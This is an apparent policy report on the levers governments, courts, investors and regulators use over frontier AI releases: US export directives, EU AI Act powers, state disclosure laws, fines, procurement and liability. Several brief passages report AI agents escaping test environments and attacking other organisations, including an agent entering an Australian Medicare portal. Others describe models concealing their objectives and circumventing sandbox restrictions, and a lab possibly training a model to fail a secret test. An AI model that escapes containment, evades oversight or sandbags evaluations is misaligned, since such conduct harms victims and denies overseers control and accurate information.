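1. Security agencies develop a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models do well enough to become "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
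4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer. The order gives the Commerce Department, the US center's parent department, a small role. The security agencies consult it, through NIST, when they design the process, but the order doesn't name it among those the NSA director is to consult before classifying a model.

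The action against Anthropic, ten days after the order, probably didn't contradict it in law. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the action a "stark contradiction" because the order explicitly creates no mandatory licence or clearance. But the relevant clause limits only what that section of the order authorises, and another clause leaves the departments' existing powers, including export controls, intact.

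In practice, though, a company can hardly treat the process as optional. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they don't follow the order's process. Anthropic could not have followed all of that process, because seven days passed between the signing and the launch, and agencies had until 1 August to design it. Officials therefore treated Fable 5 as a first test of rules they had not yet written.

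The administration had finalised the framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It covers tests of models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Officials presented it to selected companies the next day and planned to show the details only to those taking part, three people told Axios (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The White House had still not published it by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

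Officials have good reason to keep the test itself secret, because a lab that knew the questions could train its model to fail and so keep it off the list of covered models. That doesn't justify hiding how officials choose trusted partners, how long a review can last or which results lead to restrictions.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It recommends that independent, federally funded research centres check the assessments and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a voluntary process leaves gaps if major developers stay out or the review is too short to find the risks.

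### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, two weeks after the directive to Anthropic. Instead, it released the model to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said the government had asked it to do this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed the original plan and called the change "bad news". According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

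This is unusually good evidence of influence. Altman stated the original plan, the new one and the reason for the change, and he had no obvious reason to tell customers that the government had overruled him. OpenAI also objected in public, warning that such limits "should not become the long-term default". The restriction lasted at least 12 days. If a new model raises revenue by 20%, as guessed earlier, a 12-day delay would defer about $330 million in revenue at OpenAI's autumn run rate.

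The request came with no published legal order, so OpenAI probably agreed partly because of the threat behind it. Before 12 June, OpenAI could have thought the government very unlikely to pull a commercial model from the market. Anthropic's experience must have made the threat far more credible. OpenAI may also have had other reasons, such as wanting goodwill with an administration that buys its products.

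There is no public evidence that the US center asked for the delay or recommended ending it. The table gives the highest step each change reached, counting a temporary withdrawal as a delay.

| Model | What the government did | What the company did | Duration | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Export-control directive | Withdrew it worldwide | 18 days | 4 |
| Fable 5 | Negotiated over its return | Added a filter | Lasting | 2 |
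| Mythos 5 | Export-control directive | Withdrew it from all partners | 14 days | 4 |
| Mythos 5 | Approved a list of users | Restricted it to American organisations at first | From 26 June | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 | Request | Limited it to selected partners, delaying the public launch | At least 12 days | 4 |

### What the shutdown cost, and when it would work again

Anthropic obeyed the directive within hours despite commercial pressure. It was preparing to go public, had just launched its best model and disagreed with the directive. But knowingly defying an export order is a crime, and executives would not risk prosecution for a launch. Large investment may even have made the company comply faster, because a fight with the government could have frightened the investors it was about to approach.

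The shutdown's effect on Anthropic's sales is hard to see. The company's reported growth implies that its run rate rose from about $47 billion in the second quarter, when almost all of the shutdown took place, to $68 billion in the third.

These figures don't show how much losing Fable 5 cost Anthropic. Its older models stayed on sale throughout, and Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so it had no sales record for comparison. The third quarter also includes both Fable 5's return and later launches. If Fable 5 would have raised revenue by 20%, losing it for 18 days cost Anthropic around $460 million. The cost would be higher if some customers left for good.

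The power has limits even if courts accept it. It depends on foreign users, so a lab that can check users' nationality could keep selling a model to Americans while it argues with the government, and the next directive might stop only its foreign sales. Greenberg Traurig is already advising companies to consider nationality checks. Export law also gives officials no obvious way to stop a dangerous training run inside the United States, or to recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

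It also depends on one person's willingness to use it. Lutnick imposed the controls, chose who could have Mythos 5 and decided when Fable 5 was safe enough. A commerce secretary who cared more about a lab's success could have left both models unrestricted, regardless of what the testers found.

### Arbitrary power, allies and rivals

Critics on the left and right worry that officials could use this discretion to punish enemies. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly approving early access to a new model for only one political party. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that letting officials help choose partners could allow the administration to use the process against companies it is in conflict with. Anthropic was already in conflict with the Pentagon. That doesn't prove that Lutnick acted out of spite, but the lack of published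 criteria makes it hard for him to show otherwise.

In Congress, Democrat Gregory Meeks objected that officials increasingly make policy through private letters to individual companies. Republican Keith Self asked whether lawmakers should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

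The best argument for Lutnick's method is that it is fast. Writing a regulation with public consultation takes months, while millions of people can use a model on the day it launches. Even Conner accepts that another administration might have taken similar action against Mythos, and Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases.

But Congress could give officials an emergency power to suspend a model immediately, as long as they give reasons and the company can challenge the suspension in court, which is roughly what Conner proposes. These requirements would barely slow the government, since Lutnick's letter would have worked just as well if it had included an explanation.

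Allies have a separate complaint. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the directive cut off foreign organisations that were using Mythos 5 to defend their own systems, and that every organisation on the first approved list was American. Read literally, the directive also barred British nationals at AISI, which had helped to test Fable 5 before launch. A safety measure loses some of its benefit if it excludes one of the best testers. The later dispute over AISI's access suggests that Washington had not decided how to treat allied testers.

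Critics' objection that Washington gave Chinese developers valuable time is weaker, at least for a shutdown this short. Fable 5's absence did not help Chinese engineers build models any faster, though it may have led some customers to try Chinese models. While Fable 5 was offline, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 had the best score among available models on a test of tasks that take several weeks, according to Tom's Hardware. Fable 5 regained the top score when it returned.

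Repeated shutdowns would be more damaging. A foreign bank that builds its software on an American model now has to consider that Washington could shut the model off with a letter on a Friday evening. The bank can avoid that risk by running a model on its own machines, and many of the strongest models it can run that way are Chinese.

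## What can binding laws force developers to do, and are the fines large enough?

Binding laws can force AI companies to hand over information, report accidents and open their models to outside testers. In the European Union, they can also force a company to take a model off the market. California and New York require disclosure but let the company decide whether to release a model. Most fines are small compared with what a lab can earn by launching early, so the threat of losing a market may influence companies more than a fine.

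### The AI Office's powers, from a letter to a recall

The EU AI Act doesn't require a licence to launch a model, but every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also test them, secure them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

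The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, called "technical compliance dialogues", and to use formal powers only when talks are not sufficient. Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The mildest power is a request for information. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission ask for the documents a provider had to prepare, and anything else it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. The Commission must give its reasons and a deadline, and the provider "shall supply" the information.

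If the answers aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour), its source code and the machines that host it, at any level of access the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record the test, whereas AISI can only ask labs to promise not to log its questions.

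Next come orders to change something. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds of measure:

1. The provider must do what is needed to comply with its basic duties.
2. It must reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern".
3. It must restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Oddly, the evaluation condition applies only to the second measure. The most drastic measure only has to be "necessary and appropriate", although a court would probably expect strong evidence before upholding a recall. The Office can also negotiate first. If a lab offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Lawfare compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often promise to change their conduct to end an investigation.

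The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine when a provider intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, withholds or falsifies information, refuses access for an evaluation, or ignores a required measure. The provider gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

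The steps need not come in this order. The July regulation lets the Commission issue urgent interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only an initial finding that the provider has broken the Act, together with a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects. This power is the closest equivalent in EU law to Lutnick's letter to Anthropic.

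A lab could go to court to challenge the Commission's power to block a launch as an interim measure. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 don't mention interim measures, and the Commission wrote the regulation under clauses that let it set the procedures for evaluations and fines. The lab's lawyers would argue that blocking a launch is a new power, which only the EU's legislators can create. The Commission could reply that the power to recall a model is of little use if a dangerous model has to stay on sale during the investigation.

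### What the code of practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts gave the Commission in July 2025, turns the Act's general duties into specific steps. The code's three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it meets its duties another way.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI all signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign at all. Lawfare notes that the Commission has promised signatories more trust, while other companies can expect more requests and more detailed questions. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

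Under the safety chapter, each lab should write down in advance what level of risk it would accept, test the model against that level and report the results to the AI Office. The lab should go ahead only if the risks are acceptable by its own criteria. This gives the Office a written standard to hold the lab to, but a lab that wants to launch quickly has a reason to set a lenient one.

The chapter also calls for labs to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. The definition of independence was still unsettled shortly before enforcement began. In June, the Office used the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) to ask experts what qualifications and independence it should require of evaluators. Strict requirements would make it harder for a lab to pick a friendly tester, but could also leave few evaluators who are both independent and skilled enough.

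### Four months of questions

Before August, European officials depended on developers' goodwill. In *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, Pisonero Hernández says the EU's cybersecurity agency was discussing how to gain secure access to a model that Anthropic had offered to share.

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides the requests into two groups. The first covered safety, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The second went to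 more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data and had stayed out of the informal talks.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which may have made them look optional. Under the Act's rules on AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request. Article 91, which covers models, has no such exception, and a provider that fails to answer risks a fine.

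The Commission then turned to the summer's accidents, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, convened the Office's panel of scientists. On the panel's advice, the Office sent both companies questions about the accidents, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Virkkunen linked the danger to commercial pressure, saying that competition was hard and some companies might release products they had not tested enough, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

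In early November the Office sent more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had taken place in Europe. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

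Both companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, unnamed people said that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against the two companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

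In its first four months, the Commission publicly used only the mildest of its powers. That is quick by its own standards. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, it opened its first case within months of gaining its powers but issued no fines in the first year. The first fine, €120 million for Musk's social network X, came in December 2025, almost two years after that case began. The Office also has only about 40 safety staff to read the answers.

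There is no public evidence yet that the questions changed a release. They may have had a less visible effect inside the labs, since a lab that must list its accidents for a regulator first has to look for them.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

The planned cases could fail because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests and training. Some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't apply. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission won't enforce the rules during testing, but said they apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

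The labs can object that this makes the law depend on luck. If two companies ran the same test with the same precautions, the Act would apply only to the one whose agent escaped. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers of the most powerful models to reduce risks from developing them, as well as from selling or using them. That duty would mean little if it began only at launch. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that it could treat the escapes as failures of risk assessment during internal research. This argument doesn't depend on where the agent ended up, but it conflicts more directly with the exemption.

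A ruling for the Commission would give a public body legal power over training, where outsiders currently have very little. If the Commission loses, a lab could have a serious accident with an unreleased model and would not have to explain it to the AI Office.

### American states ask for disclosure

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first American state law written for frontier labs. New York followed with the RAISE Act in December, and Illinois legislators have taken up the same subject in SB 315. The table compares the California and New York laws with the EU's.

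| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | Similar large developers, above $500 million in yearly revenue | All providers of general-purpose models; extra duties for models with systemic risk |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Document, test and secure models, reduce serious risks, report incidents |
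| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Mandatory outside audit | No | No | Outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
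| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
| Can officials stop a release? | No | No | Yes |

New York nearly went further. In June 2025 its legislature passed a bill that would have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that dropped the ban, cut the fines by 90% and brought the law close to California's.

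A duty to disclose can still restrict a release indirectly. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so if a developer commits in its framework to withholding models above a certain level of risk, releasing one breaks the law. But the developer can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer under pressure would probably weaken its framework before a launch rather than break it. In February 2026, two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic openly dropped its own pledge to pause.

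Disclosure is also weaker when nobody checks it. Two California bills from 2025 dealt with outside checks. SB 813, as introduced, would have let developers choose to have their AI models certified by state-approved private bodies, and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, with a way to report misconduct. Neither bill, in that form, would have let California stop a launch. The certifiers under SB 813 would also have had a reason to be lenient, because they would have competed for customers who wanted to pass.

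Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this approach depends on judges ruling against the laws. Congress could override the laws directly, and an early draft of the Great American AI Act would have done so for some of them.

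Labs reasonably complain about having to follow many different rules, but the complaint is weaker for these two laws because New York largely copied California's. If the federal government overrode them without imposing duties of its own, it would remove reporting rules that cost the labs little. Even a failed attempt to override a state law can weaken it, because a company that expects Congress or a court to block the law has less reason to fear its penalties.

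### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government was told on 10 September. Until then, officials couldn't fix the vulnerability, look for damage or warn the operators of similar sites.

A reporting duty would have shortened only part of the delay. For at least a month, OpenAI itself didn't know what its agent had done, so it couldn't have reported it. Shortening that part would take better monitoring, which a law can also require.

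The second part lasted between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. The report would have been due no later than 3 September under a 72-hour rule like New York's, and no later than 5 September under the EU code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI might have met California's 15-day limit if it learned of the access on or after 26 August.

However, none of these laws would have required OpenAI to tell Australia about the incident. They require developers to report to the authorities that enforce them, in California, New York or the EU. California's law might not have covered the incident, because its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The definition also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control, but an agent that quietly enters a government website could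 fall outside it.

Requiring labs to notify the victim would fill this gap better than shortening the deadline. Privacy laws already require companies to tell people about many leaks of their data, and a similar rule could apply when a lab's agent enters somebody else's system.

### When does a fine deter?

By the earlier test for leverage, a fine deters a breach if the amount multiplied by the chance of having to pay it exceeds the gain from the breach.

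For the earlier example lab, with a $65 billion run rate, launching 30 days sooner is worth about $1.1 billion in revenue, or $36 million a day. California's maximum penalty of $1 million equals the revenue from launching about 40 minutes sooner. Even if the lab were certain to pay the penalty, delaying a launch by an afternoon to finish a safety report would cost it more. The lab would need to commit more than 1,000 separate violations, each punished in full, for the fines to match the revenue from a 30-day head start.

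The penalty works better for duties that cost little to obey. Suppose filing an incident report takes $50,000 of lawyers' and engineers' time, and a lab that stays silent has a 10% chance of a $1 million fine. The expected fine is $100,000, so filing is cheaper. But if the report would also scare off a customer worth $20 million, staying silent is cheaper even if the fine is certain. The penalty is therefore weakest for the incidents the public would most want to know about.

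The EU's maximum fine, 3% of annual revenue, is much larger. Anthropic's reported growth implies revenue of about $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.7 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's revenue will be about $50 billion and the maximum fine about $1.5 billion.

A fine at that level could outweigh the $1.1 billion gain only if the lab put the chance of paying the full amount above about 70%. If the lab counts only the $700 million or so left after serving costs and partner fees, the threshold falls to about 47%.

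Those are high probabilities. To collect a fine, the Commission has to notice the breach, prove it and win in court. If the chances of these steps were 50%, 50% and 80%, the overall chance would be 20%, and the expected fine would be $300 million. That would cancel the gain from launching about eight days early. These percentages are guesses, and the calculation assumes the maximum fine, which the Commission may well not impose. By law it must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

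The Commission has up to five years to fine a breach. Each formal step, even a request for information, restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, so a lab can't count on the Office's small staff running out of time.

### Growth shrinks the fine

The 3% is calculated on turnover from the preceding financial year, but the best-selling labs have been growing so fast that last year's revenue is a poor guide to what they can afford. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11* explains that turnover covers the whole corporate group, so the rule is harsher on Google, which has a large advertising business, than on a company that sells only AI.

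If a company's revenue this year is *g* times last year's, a fine of 3% of last year's revenue is 3%/*g* of this year's.

| Revenue compared with the previous year | Maximum fine as a share of current revenue | Days of current sales |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3% | 11 |
| 2 times | 1.5% | 5.5 |
| 3 times | 1% | 3.7 |
| 5 times | 0.6% | 2.2 |
| 10 times | 0.3% | 1.1 |

Anthropic's sales were rising before 2026, so its 2025 revenue was probably less than four times its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, or about $19 billion. A fine imposed in December 2026 could therefore be no more than about $580 million, less than 1% of its third-quarter run rate. Even if Anthropic were certain to pay it, the fine wouldn't cancel the gain from a 30-day head start.

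If "preceding" means the year before the decision, as it does in EU competition law, delaying the decision by a few weeks until January would raise the cap on a fine for Anthropic from under $580 million to about $1.5 billion. A slow investigation of a growing company raises the maximum fine, but it also gives the company longer to profit from the breach. Legislators could instead base the cap on revenue in the 12 months before the decision, or on what the company gained by breaking the rule.

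### Why losing the market may matter more

The loss from an order to withdraw a model grows with the company's current sales, and the order takes away what the lab broke the rules to get. Suppose a quarter of the example lab's revenue comes from the EU (this share is a guess). If European customers go back to the lab's older models, the lab loses only their share of the extra revenue from the withdrawn model, about $9 million a day, and would take five and a half months to lose $1.5 billion. If they all move to a rival, the lab loses about $45 million a day and reaches that sum in 34 days.

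A withdrawal from the market also takes effect at once, whereas a fine may come years after the executives who chose the launch date have left. A lab that is raising money or has just listed its shares would have a much harder time explaining a lost market to investors than a one-off fine.

The legal backing for a withdrawal order is weaker than this suggests. If a lab ignores one, the penalty under Article 101 is another fine of up to 3%. Defying an American export order, by contrast, is a crime. Still, a lab with offices and business customers in Europe would find it hard to defy the Commission openly. Banks and hospitals are unlikely to keep using a model that the Commission has ordered off the market, and continued defiance could bring further fines.

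The lab could also leave the EU market and keep selling elsewhere. This would protect European customers from a faulty product, but not from an agent running on a server in California that attacks a European website.

The Commission also has reasons to hesitate to ban a model. European companies would lose a tool that their American competitors still had, and President Trump already accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American firms. A lab that expects the Commission to back down will largely ignore the threat, however much it would lose from a withdrawal. A threat to restrict a model for a few weeks while the lab repairs a specific flaw would be more believable, and the Commission's power over interim measures may be most useful for that.

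## Can government contracts, lawsuits and investor rules change what labs do?

Governments can also pressure a lab through its customers, investors and insurers, usually without passing a law specific to AI. In the best-documented case, the Pentagon got Anthropic to give up most of its limits on military use, which changed the lab's behaviour in the wrong direction for safety.

| Means | Who acts | What a lab could lose | How a safety finding could trigger it |
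|---|---|---|---|
| Government contracts | The department that buys the model | Sales to the department and its contractors | The department makes a repair a condition of purchase |
| Securities disclosure | Investors, including shareholders who sue | Share value and damages | The finding makes the lab's statements to investors misleading |
| Consumer protection | Federal Trade Commission | Freedom to run its business as it likes, and later fines | The finding contradicts a safety claim to customers |
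| Liability | People the model has harmed | Damages | The finding shows that the lab knew of the danger |
| Insurance | Insurers | Its cover, or a low premium | The insurer demands a repair before it renews the policy |

Competition law works differently, because it can discourage labs from slowing down together.

### The Pentagon blacklists Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025, under a usage policy written for the government. That September it demanded access to them for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This account comes from the company's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Nolan reports that talks between the two collapsed over the winter, and that in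 February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

On 4 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, sent Anthropic two notices designating it a supply-chain risk, each under a different procurement law. The government normally reserves this label for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The designation stops military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

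Anthropic challenged the notices in separate courts, with opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, ruling that officials had violated the company's right to free speech because they wanted to make a "public example" of it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1.

The law covers suppliers who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority of the Washington judges took this to include simply controlling how the product works. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but on this reading the case depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Since Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the model would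 refuse authorised military tasks. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had stretched a law about hostile foreigners to cover nearly every government contractor, and that Hegseth had not given the company the required notice and chance to respond. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to grant one because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). On 20 November the request was still pending and the designation remained in force.

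### What the dispute shows about buying power

Anthropic says a large customer persuaded it to abandon most of its usage limits. The company had a reason to look flexible in court, but no obvious reason to invent concessions that its safety-minded supporters might dislike. It still refused to give up the last two limits, although it says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. No court has confirmed that figure.

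The military contract was worth far less, at most $200 million, or about 1% of the $16.3 billion in revenue that Hindustan Times reports for the first half of 2026. The example lab with a $65 billion run rate would gain as much revenue by launching a model five or six days sooner. The larger threat was that other customers would follow the Pentagon. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they may delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

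Anthropic's refusal doesn't fit the simple formula for leverage, which assumes that a lab cares only about its expected losses. Anthropic's leaders may have acted on principle, or feared losing staff and the trust of other customers. A department that asked a lab to add a safeguard would probably meet less resistance, because the lab wouldn't have to break a public promise.

A department could, for example, buy only models that the US center has tested, and withhold payment until the lab fixes any serious flaws. There is no public sign that the center was involved in the designation. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. The bill would at least use military buying power to get safety information.

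Such conditions would have limits. A lab could fix the government's version of a model and sell the flawed one to everyone else. A department that depends on a model also can't credibly threaten to stop using it immediately. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing a CNBC report, says the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed.

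The September ruling could discourage safeguards. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons is also a restriction that a lab builds into its model, so under the majority's reading, a department that found it inconvenient might call it a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon has not done this, but a lab that hopes for military contracts now has a reason to ask before adding such a filter.

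### What a listed company must tell investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) covering its business, accounts and main risks. Investors can sue if the statement misstates a material fact or leaves out one that it should include. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Once listed, the company must publish quarterly and annual reports.

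The SEC does not judge whether Anthropic's products are safe. The front page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor confirmed the document's accuracy. OpenAI's filing is still confidential, so outsiders can't compare the two companies' warnings.

According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and may fail to spot abilities it should restrict. It also said its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline".

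A regulator's finding could affect the share price even if the regulator is unlikely to act on it. Suppose the AI Office publicly reports a serious flaw in a model, and investors think there is a 10% chance that it will order the model off the market and that such an order would reduce the company's value by 5%. The shares should then fall by 0.5%, or about $6.5 billion at Anthropic's first-day valuation. That is nearly six times the revenue the example lab would defer by waiting 30 days, so executives who own shares would have a good reason to fix the flaw before it becomes public.

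This works only if investors learn of the finding. Voluntary testers report privately to the lab, and securities law doesn't require a lab to disclose every flaw. A flaw that engineers fix within a day is unlikely to be material.

A private finding can still create a legal problem if it makes a company's warning to investors misleading. In 2021 an American appeals court allowed shareholders to pursue a case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, which they said had described privacy failures as a possibility when its staff had already discovered one. A lab could face a similar claim if it warned that its safeguards "could" fail after AISI had shown that they did. Anthropic seems to have guarded against this by disclosing some failures. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* quotes its disclosure that models had been seen "circumventing network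 and sandbox restrictions".

But a prospectus that lists every conceivable danger protects the company from lawsuits without telling readers which dangers are serious. It also describes harm from the investor's side. If a model helps someone attack a hospital, shareholders lose money only to the extent that lawsuits, regulators or customers make the company pay. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus for the public.

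Anthropic's share price offers little evidence that investors punish a company for government disapproval. On 20 November, the day after the listing, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. The shares fell that morning, but they had begun falling before he spoke, and two weeks later they were well above the offer price. No lab has publicly blamed its disclosure duties for a delayed release, either.

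### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American consumer-protection and competition law. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's prospectus disclosed that it had received an investigative demand. The FTC uses such demands to obtain documents and answers, and can ask a court to enforce them. No charges or settlement had become public by early December.

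The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, which include claims likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. A government tester could supply evidence that a claim is misleading. For instance, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope, but AISI's test suggested the opposite. This alone wouldn't prove deception, because the tests differed and OpenAI included AISI's findings in its system card. The FTC would have a stronger case against a lab that advertised a safeguard after a tester had privately shown the lab that it didn't work.

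An FTC case is a slow way to influence a launch. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can get an order that governs the company's conduct, often for 20 years, and seek fines if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had broken a 2012 privacy order. An order against a lab could require regular outside audits, which might influence many later releases even if the first one went ahead on time.

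Politics could also affect whom the FTC pursues. Anthropic told investors that its public positions on AI could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government purchasing, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, citing Politico. An industry-wide inquiry is less likely to look politically motivated than an inquiry into one company.

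### Proving that a lab caused the harm

A person harmed by an AI model can sue the lab for negligence. In most American states, they must show that the lab owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused their loss. Judges sometimes decide what care was reasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. For example, if a $5 million repair would have removed a 1% chance of $1 billion in damage, an expected harm of $10 million, a lab that skipped it was probably negligent.

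Causation is harder to prove. The victim normally has to show that reasonable care by the lab would more likely than not have prevented the harm. Suppose 6% of attacks on hospitals succeed without help from an AI model, and 10% succeed with it. Of every ten successful attacks that used the model, four would have failed without it. But each hospital can show only a 40% chance that the attack on it was one of those four, so all ten could lose in court.

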